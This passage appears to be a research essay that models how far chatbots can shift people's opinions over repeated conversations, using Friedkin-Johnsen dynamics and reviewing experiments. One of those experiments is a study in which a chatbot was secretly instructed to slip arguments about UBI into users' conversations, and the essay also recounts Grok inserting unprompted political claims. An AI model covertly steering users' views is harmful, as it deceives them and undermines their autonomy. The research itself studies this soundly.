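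The long-run shift can be larger or smaller than the first one, depending on when people are surveyed. Right after a conversation, it is almost 1.5 times the first shift, and right before one, it is only slightly more than half the first shift. If many people talk to the chatbot once a month on different dates, a survey on a single day includes people at every stage of the cycle. Their average shift would be about 11.3 points, slightly less than the first shift of 12.

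This is consistent with the earlier result that the shift never falls below the first one while the persuader keeps talking. In the Friedkin-Johnsen equation, x is the opinion after both the move toward the persuader and the pull back to the anchor, so with p = c and 1−θ = m, its equilibrium is the trough. The peaks grow from 12 to 17.4 points and the troughs from 4.7 to 6.8, both by a factor of 1.45. The shift seems to shrink only if someone compares the first peak with a later trough.

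Even the troughs end up above the first peak if the share of the effect that survives between conversations, m, is greater than 1/(2−c), or 56% in this example. The table shows how much the timing matters, assuming the effect fades at a constant rate that leaves 39% after 30 days.

| Time between conversations | Share that survives | Peak | Trough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 97% | 53.4 | 51.7 |
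| 1 week | 80% | 33.5 | 26.9 |
| 1 month | 39% | 17.4 | 6.8 |
| 3 months | 6% | 12.6 | 0.7 |

With daily conversations, the person's opinion ends up within ten points of the persuader's, although the person's own anchor has not moved. The first 12 days account for 95% of that shift. With three months between conversations, each one has almost the same effect as the first.

The weekly and daily figures are probably too high, and the trough for three months too low, because effects seem to fade quickly at first and slowly later. At the initial rate of decay in Coppock and colleagues' op-ed experiment, 63% of an effect would remain after a week, and weekly conversations would produce peaks of 24.3 points and troughs of 15.4.

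The table also assumes that every conversation closes a fifth of the remaining distance. That may be realistic for the second conversation about immigration, but by the twentieth the chatbot will have few new arguments and the user may be tired of the subject.

Friedkin and Johnsen conceded in 1999 that people don't influence one another "in the simultaneous way that is assumed" in their model. In *Gossips and Prejudices* (2013), Frasca, Ravazzi and colleagues replaced the simultaneous updates with random meetings. At each step, one person hears one contact and averages that contact's opinion with their own current and initial opinions. Sometimes the random draw pairs a person with themselves, and their opinion only moves back toward their initial one.

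Opinions in this version keep moving up and down within a limited range, but each person's average over time converges. Frasca and colleagues prove that, with suitable weights, this average converges to the equilibrium of the original model. For chatbot persuasion, this means that even if the model is correct, one person's answer on one day is a poor guide to their long-run opinion, and an average over many days is a much better one.

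### Whether several messages move people further than one

The model predicts that several messages will produce a larger shift than one, as long as some of the earlier effect survives. It also predicts that the share of the shift remaining a week after the last message will be the same regardless of the number of messages.

*Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* contradicts both, at least for climate change. The study surveyed 2,588 people five times over up to ten weeks. Some received one persuasive message and others received three, either two days or a week apart. Three messages did not persuade people more than one did in absolute terms, but a week after treatment, 83% of the effect of three messages remained, compared with 32% of the effect of one.

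If 32% of an effect survives a week, three weekly messages should have produced about 1.4 times the shift of a single message, and three messages sent two days apart should have produced about twice the shift. The shift didn't increase at all, which suggests that the later messages mostly restored the part that had faded. That could happen if the messages repeated the same case, so that someone who had just read the third had no more reasons to agree than someone who had just read the first.

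The greater durability is harder to explain with a fixed anchor and a single θ. People may remember an argument better after hearing it three times. But the advantage was gone after eight weeks, when 6 to 8% of people remained persuaded, with no difference between one message and three.

An older experiment on news coverage also found that repetition makes effects last longer. According to Communication Currents, people who read several articles with the same framing over two weeks still showed an effect four weeks after the last one. The effect of a single article was smaller after two weeks and had disappeared after six. Timing explains part of this difference, because the group that read several articles had finished only four weeks before the six-week survey, while the single-article group had finished six weeks before it. Under the model, more of the recent effect would remain even without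 any accumulation. Repetition had the strongest effect on people with moderate political knowledge.

Campaign advertising is a better example of accumulation with decay. In an analysis summarised by The Journalist's Resource, about half of the advertising effect on election day came from the final week's ads, and the rest came from what remained of the effect of ads in the five weeks before. If a campaign ran the same number of ads every week, about half of the effect would survive from one week to the next, and six weeks of ads would move voters about twice as far as the last week alone. Campaigns usually advertise more as the election approaches, so the true survival rate may be higher.

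Repeating a message can move some people away from the position it promotes. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes a study in which repeated climate messages increased support for climate policy among people who viewed scientific authority favorably. Among people who were suspicious of it, the messages became harder to understand and more exhausting to read with repetition, and support fell. The Friedkin-Johnsen model can't produce that fall, just as it couldn't reproduce the backlash on Twitter. The five-wave panel showed no such backlash, and no difference between supporters of different parties.

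Accumulation is difficult to measure precisely. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) had people read a Fox News article against legalising marijuana, an MSNBC article in favour or an article about grocery shopping. A week later, they read another article from one of these outlets. Only 1,192 people had both articles chosen at random, spread over nine combinations. The researchers estimated that the effect of two Fox articles was between −5 and 5.7 times the effect of one.

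Baum and colleagues calculated that a conclusive experiment with the simplest design would need 12,146 people, even if a second Fox article added as much as the first. The model predicts a smaller gain. If half of the first article's effect survives the week, two articles would have about 1.5 times the effect of one. Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many people, or almost 50,000.

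The test would be easier with chatbots, because their effects are larger. A Fox article moved opinions by 0.13 standard deviations in that experiment, while an openly persuasive conversation can move them by 0.36. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so about 7,000 people might be enough.

### Four weekly conversations

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta et al., 2026) describes a dataset that seems well suited to the question. In spring 2025, 770 Italian adults each had four weekly conversations with a language model. Each participant kept the same model and topic throughout. The topics were climate change, health misinformation and anxiety about mathematics, and the models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and one from Mistral.

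In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026), participants began each conversation by writing at least 50 words about their position, and the exchange then lasted ten turns. Afterwards they rated how strong their initial arguments still seemed and how much the conversation had changed their view. These ratings changed little from week to week, typically by about 10 points out of 100. People who started out highly convinced rarely became much less so, and almost nobody moved from one end of the scale to the other in a single week.

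Carrillo and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people stay anchored to their initial opinions. If so, it would be evidence of high stubbornness even under repeated exposure. With weekly conversations and 80% survival, the peaks in the model should have risen from 12 points after the first conversation to 19.7, 24.7 and 27.8 after the next three, so ratings after the first and fourth conversations should differ by about 16 points.

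But that prediction applies to a persuader who argues for a fixed position, and the chatbots in this study had none. They had a hidden instruction to point out fallacies in the participant's first message. Later instructions were only to keep their answers short and not let the participant change the subject. Someone worried about climate change may have talked to a chatbot that agreed with them but pointed out a few flaws in their reasoning. The interface also encouraged participants to challenge the chatbot, for example by telling it why it was wrong.

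The study had no control group without AI conversations, so we can't tell how much the answers would have changed anyway. It also had no rating from before the first conversation. If that conversation had a large effect and the later ones only maintained it, the answers would look as stable as if none of the conversations had any effect. Stable answers are compatible with a stubborn person, an ineffective chatbot or an opinion that has already settled.

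The ratings measure opinion change indirectly. Participants who say that a conversation changed their view by 60 points out of 100 are reporting how influenced they felt, not their positions before and after. This feeling varied more than their conviction did. Carrillo and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that chatbots may make people feel influenced without changing their underlying opinion.

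Dropout may also matter. Of 2,644 people who registered, 814 completed all four conversations, and the researchers excluded 44 of them during quality checks. People who found the chatbot annoying or unconvincing could have dropped out at any of the four conversations.

The study is more informative about differences between people. Characteristics such as trust in language models explained 17% of the variation in self-reported opinion change. Adding a stable level for each participant raised this to 55%. Some people consistently reported more influence than others, as we would expect if θ or p differs from person to person. However, the same pattern would appear if some people habitually choose high numbers on any scale.

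### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argues in passing

In the summer of 2026, Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla ran a much stronger test, which they report in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They tested what happens if a company secretly instructs its chatbot to promote a political opinion. Something similar had happened in May 2025, when the chatbot Grok began to insert claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects.

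The researchers built their own chatbot platform, with web search, voice conversations and a phone app, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants first spent four weeks using it for tasks such as planning trips, and their trust in it rose slightly. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

- For 1,422 people, the chatbot had a secret instruction to argue against their existing view on universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone without conditions.
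- Another 1,106 people used the same chatbot without the instruction.
- The remaining 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, but had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI at the end.

The researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to add one or two sentences for or against UBI if a conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty. It could do this at most once per conversation, and only if there was a natural opening. The researchers paid participants in all groups for every week in which they had at least ten conversations.

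Velez and colleagues chose UBI because they expected opinions on it to be easy to change. Few politicians talk about it, it has supporters in both parties, and everyday questions about work and money provide openings to discuss it. On their platform, these questions made up 4.5% of conversations and economic problems another 1.8%, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion.

After eight weeks, 2,566 people answered three questions about UBI, had a conversation inside the survey, and then answered the same questions again. In the third group, the chatbot openly argued against each person's view of UBI. The others talked about their impressions of autumn.

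Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to 0.069 standard deviations, so the effect is statistically significant only in the preregistered one-sided test. The single open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations (interval 0.31 to 0.41), or 0.49 points.

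Velez and colleagues treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in a referendum. Stealth persuasion would have changed the result by 1 percentage point, with an interval that includes zero, while the open conversation would have changed it by 21 percentage points.

Participants also answered one of the UBI questions every week. The effect was not significant in any of the seven weekly surveys. The estimates ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 standard deviations, with no clear upward trend.

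The weekly surveys were too imprecise to reliably detect accumulation, so this result is weak evidence against it. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.017 to 0.020. If the effect had grown steadily from zero to 0.034 over the eight weeks, the total change would have been less than two standard errors.

### How often people heard the argument

Few people heard much about UBI. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned it to only a third of the stealth group. The researchers had expected the chatbot to mention it to almost everyone, so they added an economic news story to each user's daily digest and suggestions for economic topics to the home page in all three groups. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had seen at least one mention, a share that would otherwise have taken 11 more weeks to reach.

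Even then, UBI came up in only 3.4% of the group's conversations, and in some of those the chatbot hedged instead of taking its assigned side. The average participant had 1.2 conversations in which the chatbot argued that side, and more than half had none.

In the stealth group, the chatbot waited for suitable openings, and these were rare. Most people therefore experienced something closer to a single weak exposure, or none at all, so the model's prediction for eight weeks of regular persuasion hardly applies to them.

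They may be even rarer outside a paid study. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude were about elections or voting and about 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues of any kind.

A company could instruct its chatbot to raise politics more often, but users might notice. Compared with the control group, participants in the stealth group were already slightly more likely to say that the chatbot seemed biased (by 0.12 standard deviations) and was trying to persuade them (by 0.13). They were also less willing to recommend it or continue using it, by 0.11 standard deviations in both cases. Their use didn't fall measurably during the eight weeks, but the researchers were paying them to keep using the chatbot. If people start to avoid a persuasive chatbot, the time between conversations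 grows, and less of each conversation's effect remains when the next one begins.

### Rare exposure, weak messages, decay and stubbornness

The stealth effect was about a tenth of the effect of one open conversation. Possible reasons are that people rarely heard the argument, the argument was short, its effect had time to fade before the survey, and people may have been attached to their old view.

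Rare exposure explains only part of the difference. The secret instruction increased the share of people who heard at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If these additional people had moved as far as people did in the open conversation, the average effect would have been about 0.18 standard deviations, not 0.034. Dividing the actual effect by 0.51 gives an effect of 0.068 for those who heard an argument because of the instruction. Reaching everyone would therefore have doubled the average effect, but only to a fifth of the open conversation's.

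The table shows how the estimate changes for people who had an opening for UBI shortly before the final survey. An opening is a user message that could have led the stealth chatbot to bring up UBI.

| Who the estimate describes | Effect in SD |
|---|---|
| Everyone in the stealth group | 0.034 |
| People who heard an argument | 0.068 |
| The same, with an opening in the last 7 days | 0.087 |
| The same, with an opening in the last 24 hours | 0.14 |
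| People who had the open conversation, right afterwards | 0.36 |

Taken at face value, the table splits the tenfold difference into three factors. Rare exposure accounts for a factor of 2 and fading for another factor of 2. The remaining factor of about 2.5 would arise because a brief mention is weaker than a whole conversation.

The split between fading and weak messages is uncertain. Velez and colleagues didn't assign people to have a recent opening, and those who had asked about money or work within the last day may differ from others in ways that make them easier to persuade. The stealth chatbot also mentioned UBI in only 11% of conversations that had an opening, so many people in the 24-hour group may have last heard an argument weeks earlier.

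In a separate test on the same platform, before the UBI study began, the researchers secretly instructed the chatbot either to argue that social media benefits mental health or to present both sides. They then paid participants to discuss social media with it. The one-sided instruction moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations relative to the balanced one. The estimated effect was 0.10 after three weeks, between 0.06 and 0.08 over the next five weeks, and 0.03 after nine weeks, when it was no longer distinguishable from zero.

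This test suggests that decay alone can't explain the small UBI effect. About 58% of the social-media effect remained after three weeks and 35% after eight. If a passing mention of UBI had initially moved people by 0.36 standard deviations and the effect had faded at the same rate, at least 0.13 would have remained even for mentions in the first week, and more for later ones. The estimate for people who heard an argument was only 0.068. But changes in opinion about UBI may fade faster than changes in opinion about social media, and the later social-media estimates are imprecise.

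Secrecy doesn't seem to be the main obstacle either. The social-media instruction was just as hidden as the UBI one, but it had more than twice the effect of hearing a UBI argument. The obvious difference is that people's conversations were about social media. When the stealth chatbot raised UBI, the sentences that named it totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. If the effect were proportional to length, a mention would move people by about 0.09 standard deviations, which is close to the estimates in the table.

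The models themselves were persuasive enough. In a test before the study, one open conversation about universal basic income moved people's opinions by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2 and by 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5.

Velez and colleagues also checked whether people who were likely to hear more arguments changed their views more. They replayed each participant's conversations from the first four weeks with the secret instruction added, and counted how often the chatbot would have raised UBI. The third of participants with the highest counts went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the lowest. The effect was no larger among people with higher counts.

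Again, this is weaker evidence against accumulation than it seems. An overall effect of 0.034 standard deviations from 1.2 conversations is about 0.03 per conversation. The top third had one more conversation than the bottom third, so we would expect it to have moved about 0.03 further. The experiment was too small to detect such a difference, but its results make it unlikely that each additional mention had nearly as large an effect as an open conversation.

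Stubbornness, the remaining factor, doesn't explain why the stealth effect was small. Random assignment gave the three groups the same average stubbornness, and people in the open conversation moved by 0.36 standard deviations within minutes. The stealth group could therefore have moved much further than it did.

A comparison between supporters and opponents of UBI supports the same conclusion. The open conversation moved supporters more than opponents (0.42 against 0.22 standard deviations), while stealth persuasion moved opponents more than supporters (0.057 against 0.022). If stubbornness determined the result, the same group should have moved less in both cases. But the chatbot could slip in arguments for UBI more easily than arguments against it. People it tried to win over to UBI had an average of 3.0 conversations that mentioned the policy, compared with 1.8 for the others. The arguments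 against UBI also often began by acknowledging its benefits.

Stubbornness could still have reduced the effect by pulling people back between mentions, but in the model that pull is the same as decay. Separating the two would require knowing whether people returned to their old view because they were attached to it or because they forgot the argument. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks after the end, which would at least have measured how quickly the UBI effects faded. They cancelled it because the stealth effect was so small, so they also lost the follow-up on the open conversation.

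Because the researchers recorded every conversation, they can separate how often people heard the message from how much it affected them when they did. The experiment gives some evidence that brief mentions have weak effects, and less evidence about how fast those effects fade. It can't provide a value for θ or show how far a chatbot could move people who had an open argument with it every week.

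To study that last question, researchers could randomly assign people to one, two or four open conversations about the same issue, a week apart, and survey them before and after each one. The fall between conversations would give m directly, and the rise during each conversation would show whether c stays constant. With the values used above, the first three troughs would be at 9.6, 15.8 and 19.8 points, with each increase smaller than the last. If the troughs kept rising by equal amounts, participants would no longer be returning to the same anchor.

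## Whether the prior opinion itself moves

Every limit on persuasion derived so far assumes that the anchor stays fixed. If David's anchor is 40 before his first conversation with a chatbot and still 40 before his hundredth, a persuader at 100 can't move him past 57.1. If his anchor moves toward his opinion, even slowly, that limit no longer applies.

### Discussions that start where the last one ended

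The concatenated Friedkin-Johnsen model describes a series of discussions. Within each discussion, people have fixed anchors and average opinions as usual until they settle. Their final opinions then become their anchors for the next discussion. If s(n) is the list of anchors in discussion n, then

s(n+1) = V s(n), with V = (I−(I−Θ)W)⁻¹Θ

V is the matrix from the equilibrium formula, which turns anchors into final opinions. The new model simply applies it again and again.

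In the original model, Anna and Ben start at 20 and 80 and end at 33.3 and 60, however long they talk. In the concatenated model, they begin a second discussion at 33.3 and 60 and end it at 39.3 and 51.1. Each discussion shrinks the gap between their opinions to four ninths of its previous size, and they eventually agree on 44.

Without any stubbornness they would have agreed on 56. Stubbornness therefore still changes the opinion they agree on, but it no longer prevents them from agreeing. According to *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions*, a person's influence on the final consensus is proportional to their influence in the DeGroot model multiplied by θ/(1−θ). Anna has 40% of the influence in the DeGroot model and Ben has 60%. Because Anna is more stubborn, she has 60% in the concatenated model and Ben has 40%.

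Tian and Wang (2016) present an early version of the model in *Opinion dynamics in social networks with stubborn agents*. They assume that nobody is completely stubborn and that everyone either is partly stubborn or hears, directly or through others, from someone who is. They prove when such a group reaches consensus. At least one partly stubborn person's opinion must reach all the other partly stubborn people, directly or through others. In one of their simulations, five people have a stubbornness between 0.2 and 0.8 and five have none. Their opinions start between −2 and 2 and have practically merged by the thirtieth issue.

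*Consensus in concatenated opinion dynamics with stubborn agents* (Bernardo, Vasca and Altafini, 2023) gives four more sets of conditions that are enough for consensus when attendance and stubbornness change from one discussion to the next.

A persuader is completely stubborn, so these conditions don't apply directly. If each discussion closes a share c of the gap between one person's opinion and one persuader's, and the anchor moves with the person's opinion, a share (1−c)ⁿ of the gap remains after n discussions. With c = 0.2, ten discussions close 89% of the gap.

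Stubbornness matters here only because it affects c. If a discussion lasts until the person's opinion settles, c is (1−θ)p/(θ + (1−θ)p), the share of the gap that constant exposure closes when the anchor is fixed. For Clara, whose θ is 0.75, this is 0.21. With a fixed anchor she never moves more than 12.6 of the 60 points, but in the concatenated model she moves 54.4 points in ten discussions. Someone with a θ of 0.95 and a p of 0.4 needs 34 discussions to move halfway, but eventually ends up at the persuader's position too.

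### Reasons to think the starting point carries over

Tian and Wang justify letting the prior opinion move with path dependence, the idea that past decisions constrain later ones. Their best-known example is the width of US railway tracks, 4 feet 8.5 inches. English builders brought this width to the US from their own railways, which had copied it from tramways, which had copied it from wagons. Tian and Wang argue that people similarly carry their views from one issue to the next related one.

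This supports the idea that people don't start every discussion from scratch, but it is only weak evidence that their anchor moves. The track width stayed the same through all these changes, as a fixed anchor would. The concatenated model instead requires people to anchor on their latest opinion and drop the previous one.

The most detailed application of the model is to climate diplomacy. Bernardo, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving consensus in multilateral international negotiations*, collected attendance data for 295 United Nations meetings between 2001 and 2015, the year of the Paris Agreement. They treated each meeting as one Friedkin-Johnsen discussion and assumed that countries that spoke more often were more stubborn. In all 1,000 simulations, the countries' opinions had practically converged after 15 years, even with random changes of opinion added every year. Convergence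 took longer when countries were more stubborn.

With fixed anchors, countries that started with different positions would generally have kept some of their differences, so their agreement is slight evidence that the anchors moved. But governments can sign a treaty without changing their minds. The opinions in the simulation were also abstract numbers not tied to any particular climate policy, and the researchers had to choose the speakers at random for 37% of the meetings. The study shows that the model can produce agreement on a realistic timescale, but it doesn't test whether anyone's anchor moved.

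### When only part of a shift enters the anchor

In follow-up surveys, the effects of a conversation fade only partly. They wouldn't fade at all if the anchor moved as far as the opinion did, and they would eventually disappear if the anchor never moved. We can model partial fading by letting a share μ of each shift enter the anchor. Suppose the person's opinion then returns to the new anchor before the next conversation. Each conversation closes a share c of the remaining gap temporarily and a share μc permanently, so (1−μc)ⁿ of the original gap remains after n conversations.

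With c = 0.2 and μ = 0.14, ten conversations move the anchor by about a quarter of the gap. The table shows how many points the anchor moves for different values of μ when the gap is 60 points.

| Share of each shift that enters the anchor | 1 conversation | 5 | 10 | 50 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 5.7 | 60 |
| 14% | 1.7 | 7.9 | 14.8 | 45.5 | 60 |
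| 50% | 6 | 24.6 | 39.1 | 59.7 | 60 |
| 100% | 12 | 40.3 | 53.6 | 60.0 | 60 |

The row for 14% is an illustration, not an estimate. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 14% of the AI's effect remained 5 to 10 months after the conversations. That remainder may still have been fading, in which case less than 14% had entered the anchor. The figure is also an average over people who may differ a lot, and it doesn't show whether a tenth conversation on the same issue has as much lasting effect as the first.

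The last row is the same as the one for Felix, who has no anchor. From one conversation to the next, an anchor that follows the opinion completely has the same effect as no anchor.

Any μ above zero removes the limit in theory, but for forecasts over a few years, the size of μ matters more than whether it is exactly zero. If μ is 1%, someone who talked to the chatbot every month for four years would permanently move less than 6 points.

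### How counter-influence restores a limit

So far, nothing has pulled the anchor back. Suppose that after each conversation, friends and newspapers that still represent the person's old view undo a share d of the anchor's total shift. If A is that shift, then

A(n+1) = (1−d)[(1−μc)A(n) + μcG]

This is the one-person Friedkin-Johnsen equation again, with d in place of θ and μc in place of p. The anchor is now itself pulled toward a source. As long as that source doesn't move, even a weak pull limits the anchor's shift, which settles at (1−d)μcG/(d + (1−d)μc). With c = 0.2, μ = 0.14 and a 60-point gap, the anchor moves 44.1 points in the long run if d is 1%, and 12.1 points if d is 10%.

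Larger models give the same result. Bernardo and colleagues show that a single country that never changes its mind eventually draws all the others to its position, even in the concatenated model. If two such countries disagree, consensus is impossible. *Opinion Fluctuations and Disagreement in Social Networks* (Acemoglu, Como and colleagues, 2010) describes a model in which people meet at random and some participants, such as political parties or media sources, never update. If these participants disagree, everyone else's opinions keep fluctuating and never reach consensus. A chatbot that argues for one side therefore has much less influence in these models if another source argues just as persistently for the other.

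Singh, Moharir and Saharsrabudhe (2026), in *Opinion Dynamics with Memory Loss and Communication Delays*, calculate when such sources cancel out. People in their model express opinion 0 or 1 and remember only a limited number of recent statements. A bot with a fixed position raises everyone's long-run probability of expressing opinion 1 exactly when its strength exceeds the probability at which the network would have settled without it. This threshold doesn't depend on who is connected to whom. Several bots can cancel one another only if they are all exactly at the threshold, or if at least one is above it and at least one below. In the second case, their strengths and connections must also balance exactly, so adding an opposing bot usually reduces the effect without removing it.

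*Achieving consensus in networks of increasingly stubborn voters* (Ohlin, Bencherki and Tegling, 2024) studies the case where people also become more stubborn from one discussion to the next. If this happens fast enough, there is again a limit to how far their opinions move, even without any counter-influence. For example, if c starts at 0.2 and halves with each discussion, a person whose anchor moves fully to their new opinion each time still crosses only 35% of the gap.

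### Forgetting in a Bayesian model

A Bayesian model of belief offers another explanation for the pull toward an old opinion. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* gives each agent a tally of evidence for and against a claim, and the agent's belief is the share of the tally in favour. The starting tally represents the agent's initial stance and has size κ. Every message the agent hears adds more evidence. The larger κ is, the less each message changes the belief.

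Suppose κ is 4 and the initial belief is 40%, so the tally starts with 1.6 units for the claim and 2.4 against. A persuader's message adds one unit in favour. The tally is then 2.6 to 2.4 and the belief rises to 52%, the same 12-point shift as in the earlier examples.

If the agent forgets nothing, the initial tally stays at 4 units while new evidence accumulates, so after t messages the initial stance has a weight of 4/(4+t). The second message closes a sixth of the remaining gap, the third a seventh, and so on. The agent becomes harder to move with experience, but the slowdown is too gradual to keep the belief from approaching 100%. Closing 95% of the gap takes 76 messages, compared with 14 if every message closed a fifth of what remained.

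The paper adds forgetting through a factor γ, the share of earlier evidence that the agent keeps when a new message arrives. γ applies only to evidence gathered after the start, so the initial evidence never fades. With γ = 0.7, the new evidence levels off at 3.3 units, because each message then replaces only what the agent forgets. The initial 4 units keep 55% of the weight forever, and the belief settles at 67.3%. Each update now moves the belief toward the message and back toward the initial stance, as in the Friedkin-Johnsen model.

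So the limit depends on both whether people forget and what they forget. If the initial tally faded at the same rate as everything else, only recent messages would count. The table compares the shifts, in percentage points, for all three cases with κ = 4 and a persuader at 100%.

| What fades | 1 message | 2 | 5 | 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 20 | 33.3 | 42.9 | 60 |
| New evidence only | 12 | 17.9 | 24.6 | 26.8 | 27.3 |
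| New evidence and the initial tally | 15.8 | 27.9 | 48.3 | 58.0 | 60 |

The fixed anchor is equivalent to the middle row, in which people gradually forget what a chatbot told them but never forget why they held their first view. That might be realistic for someone whose view rests on childhood experience or religious belief. It is less plausible for someone who formed an opinion about a tax proposal from two articles last spring, because that person should gradually forget the articles too. In Singh and colleagues' model, people similarly forget old statements, but a constant term that no message can change keeps affecting what they say.

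The paper tested the belief layer with groups of 20 language-model agents that discussed whether an invented town should expand its railway or keep its roads. Some agents had a κ of 16 and started at the extremes, while the rest had a κ of 1. With forgetting, the agents' final beliefs closely matched the Friedkin-Johnsen equilibrium for all four language models tested. Without forgetting, the same population came close to consensus.

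This confirms that the mathematics still works when agents communicate in ordinary sentences. However, a formula outside the language model updated the agents' beliefs, so this kind of forgetting was built into the simulations. The paper states that its simulations don't predict how people change their opinions.

The model also doesn't fully describe what happens after a conversation. In the paper, evidence fades only when a new message arrives, so a month without messages changes nothing. If we let it fade with time as well, the 12-point shift from one message falls to 8.9, 6.5 and 4.7 points over three periods. About a quarter of the remaining shift disappears each period, and the belief eventually returns to 40%. That nearly constant rate doesn't fit the op-ed experiment by Coppock and colleagues, in which the decay almost stopped after ten days.

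### Stored opinions and opinions built on the spot

Whether an anchor can move depends partly on what an opinion is. One view in psychology is that people store evaluations in memory. Someone who has decided they dislike a politician can recall this immediately, even if they have forgotten why. Another view is that people often have no stored opinion and, when asked, build an answer from whatever comes to mind.

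If people store their evaluations, the anchor is naturally read as the stored evaluation. A chatbot's arguments might affect an answer while they are fresh, but a few weeks later the person recalls the old evaluation and gives the old answer. People can also revise a stored evaluation, however, and the revision can outlast the arguments that caused it. A voter who has concluded that a candidate is dishonest may still believe it years after forgetting what the candidate did. On this view, the anchor probably stays fixed most of the time and occasionally changes sharply.

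If people build answers on the spot, they may have no single number to return to. The anchor is then roughly the average of the relevant things they know, weighted by how easily each comes to mind. Suppose someone knows 20 relevant things, with an average position of 40, and a chatbot adds two that point to 100. Right after the conversation, each new one might count as much as two and a half old ones, which puts the answer at 52. Once all of them come to mind equally easily, the answer falls to 45.5. A bit less than half of the shift remains, because the chatbot has added to what the person knows.

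This second view explains why new information had more lasting effects than reminders in Coppock's experiments. A reminder makes an old consideration easier to recall for a while but doesn't add a new one. Refuting someone's evidence for a conspiracy theory removes considerations, which could also have a lasting effect.

The small effects in the US presidential election fit either view. Most voters probably had a stored opinion of Donald Trump, but they may also have had so many considerations that a few more made little difference.

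The two views are therefore hard to separate, and both allow the anchor to move. They differ mainly in how it moves. A stored evaluation can change suddenly and then resist further change, while a stock of considerations changes a little with every new argument. Neither view gives much reason to expect the anchor to stay exactly fixed over years of persuasion, unless something keeps restoring it, as friends and news sources can by repeating the old arguments.

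Opinions on a new issue such as universal basic income probably depend more on recent arguments than opinions on abortion or party preference do, so their anchors should move more easily. Experiments that choose issues where people are easy to persuade may therefore overstate how far anchors move in general.

### How to tell a fixed anchor from a moving one

Follow-up surveys after a single conversation aren't enough to show that anchors have partly moved, because a mix of people with fixed anchors and people with no anchors can produce the same average.

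Repeated conversations are a better test. The table shows a person's shift just before the next monthly conversation, with c = 0.2 and a 60-point gap. In both rows, 39% of the first shift remains after a month. In the second row, 14% of each new shift enters the anchor, and the rest fades faster than in the first row to keep the one-month figure at 39%.

| Shift a month after conversation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
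|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed anchor | 4.7 | 6.1 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Partly moving anchor | 4.7 | 6.9 | 8.4 | 9.8 | 12.4 | 17.2 |

The difference is less than a point after two conversations, which is too small to detect in most experiments, but almost 6 points after six. Researchers would therefore need about half a year of openly persuasive conversations, and a control group to account for changes in the news.

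A continued rise would still leave some doubt about whether the anchor has moved, because people without any anchor also keep moving. A conversation in the opposite direction could settle this. Suppose a chatbot has argued for 100 for several months, and someone who started at 40 is still at 55 some weeks after the last conversation. A second chatbot then argues for 0 and moves them to 47. After both chatbots stop, their opinion should continue to fall if their anchor is still at 40, stay at 47 if they have no anchor, and rise again if their anchor has moved to about 55.

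None of the chatbot experiments discussed so far included such a reversal. Adding one to a study that already has several conversations would require only one more conversation and one more survey. Researchers could also ask participants which of the first chatbot's arguments they remember. A rise among people who remember none of them would point to a revised stored evaluation, while a rise only among people who remember some would suggest that they build their answers from those arguments.

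## What changes when people also influence each other

In the experiments discussed so far, chatbots persuade people one at a time. When a conversation changes a participant's mind, friends and family usually still hold their old opinions. A widely used chatbot might persuade them too, which would change how far everyone's opinion moves in the Friedkin-Johnsen model.

### One person persuaded, or everyone

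David, from the earlier examples, has an anchor of 40 and a stubbornness θ of 0.5, and he gives a share p of 0.4 of his remaining weight to a persuader at 100. So far, the rest has gone to his own current opinion. Suppose it goes to his friends instead, who have the same anchor and stubbornness. His next opinion is then

0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × (0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × his friends' average opinion)

If David has many friends and is the only one who talks to the chatbot, their average opinion stays close to 40. His opinion moves to 52 at the first step and then stops, because his friends pull him back just as strongly at every later step.

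If David and his friends all talk to the chatbot, everyone is at 52 after the first step. David then hears friends at 52 instead of 40, so he moves to 55.6, and so do they. The group settles at 57.1. This is the same 17.1-point shift as in the one-person model, because the friends' average now moves as David's own current opinion did there. The one-person multiplier of 1.43 therefore also applies to someone whose friends all hear the persuader. For someone whose friends don't hear it, the multiplier is close to 1, unless that person also gives weight to their own current opinion.

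The friends of a single persuaded person move a little too, because they listen to that person. If David has ten friends who all know one another, he ends up 12.3 points from his anchor and each friend ends up 1.1 points from theirs. With a hundred friends, the figures are 12.04 and 0.1. In both cases, the friends' shifts add up to almost as much as David's, so a survey that includes only David misses nearly half the total effect.

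The difference between persuading one person and persuading everyone depends on how stubborn people are. In a large group of people like Clara (θ = 0.75), a person shifts by about 12 points if only they hear the persuader, and by 12.6 if everyone does. For people like Elena (θ = 0.2), the shifts are about 12 and 30 points. In a group of people like Felix, who has no anchor, constantly persuading one person eventually brings everyone to 100, although this takes a very long time in a large group.

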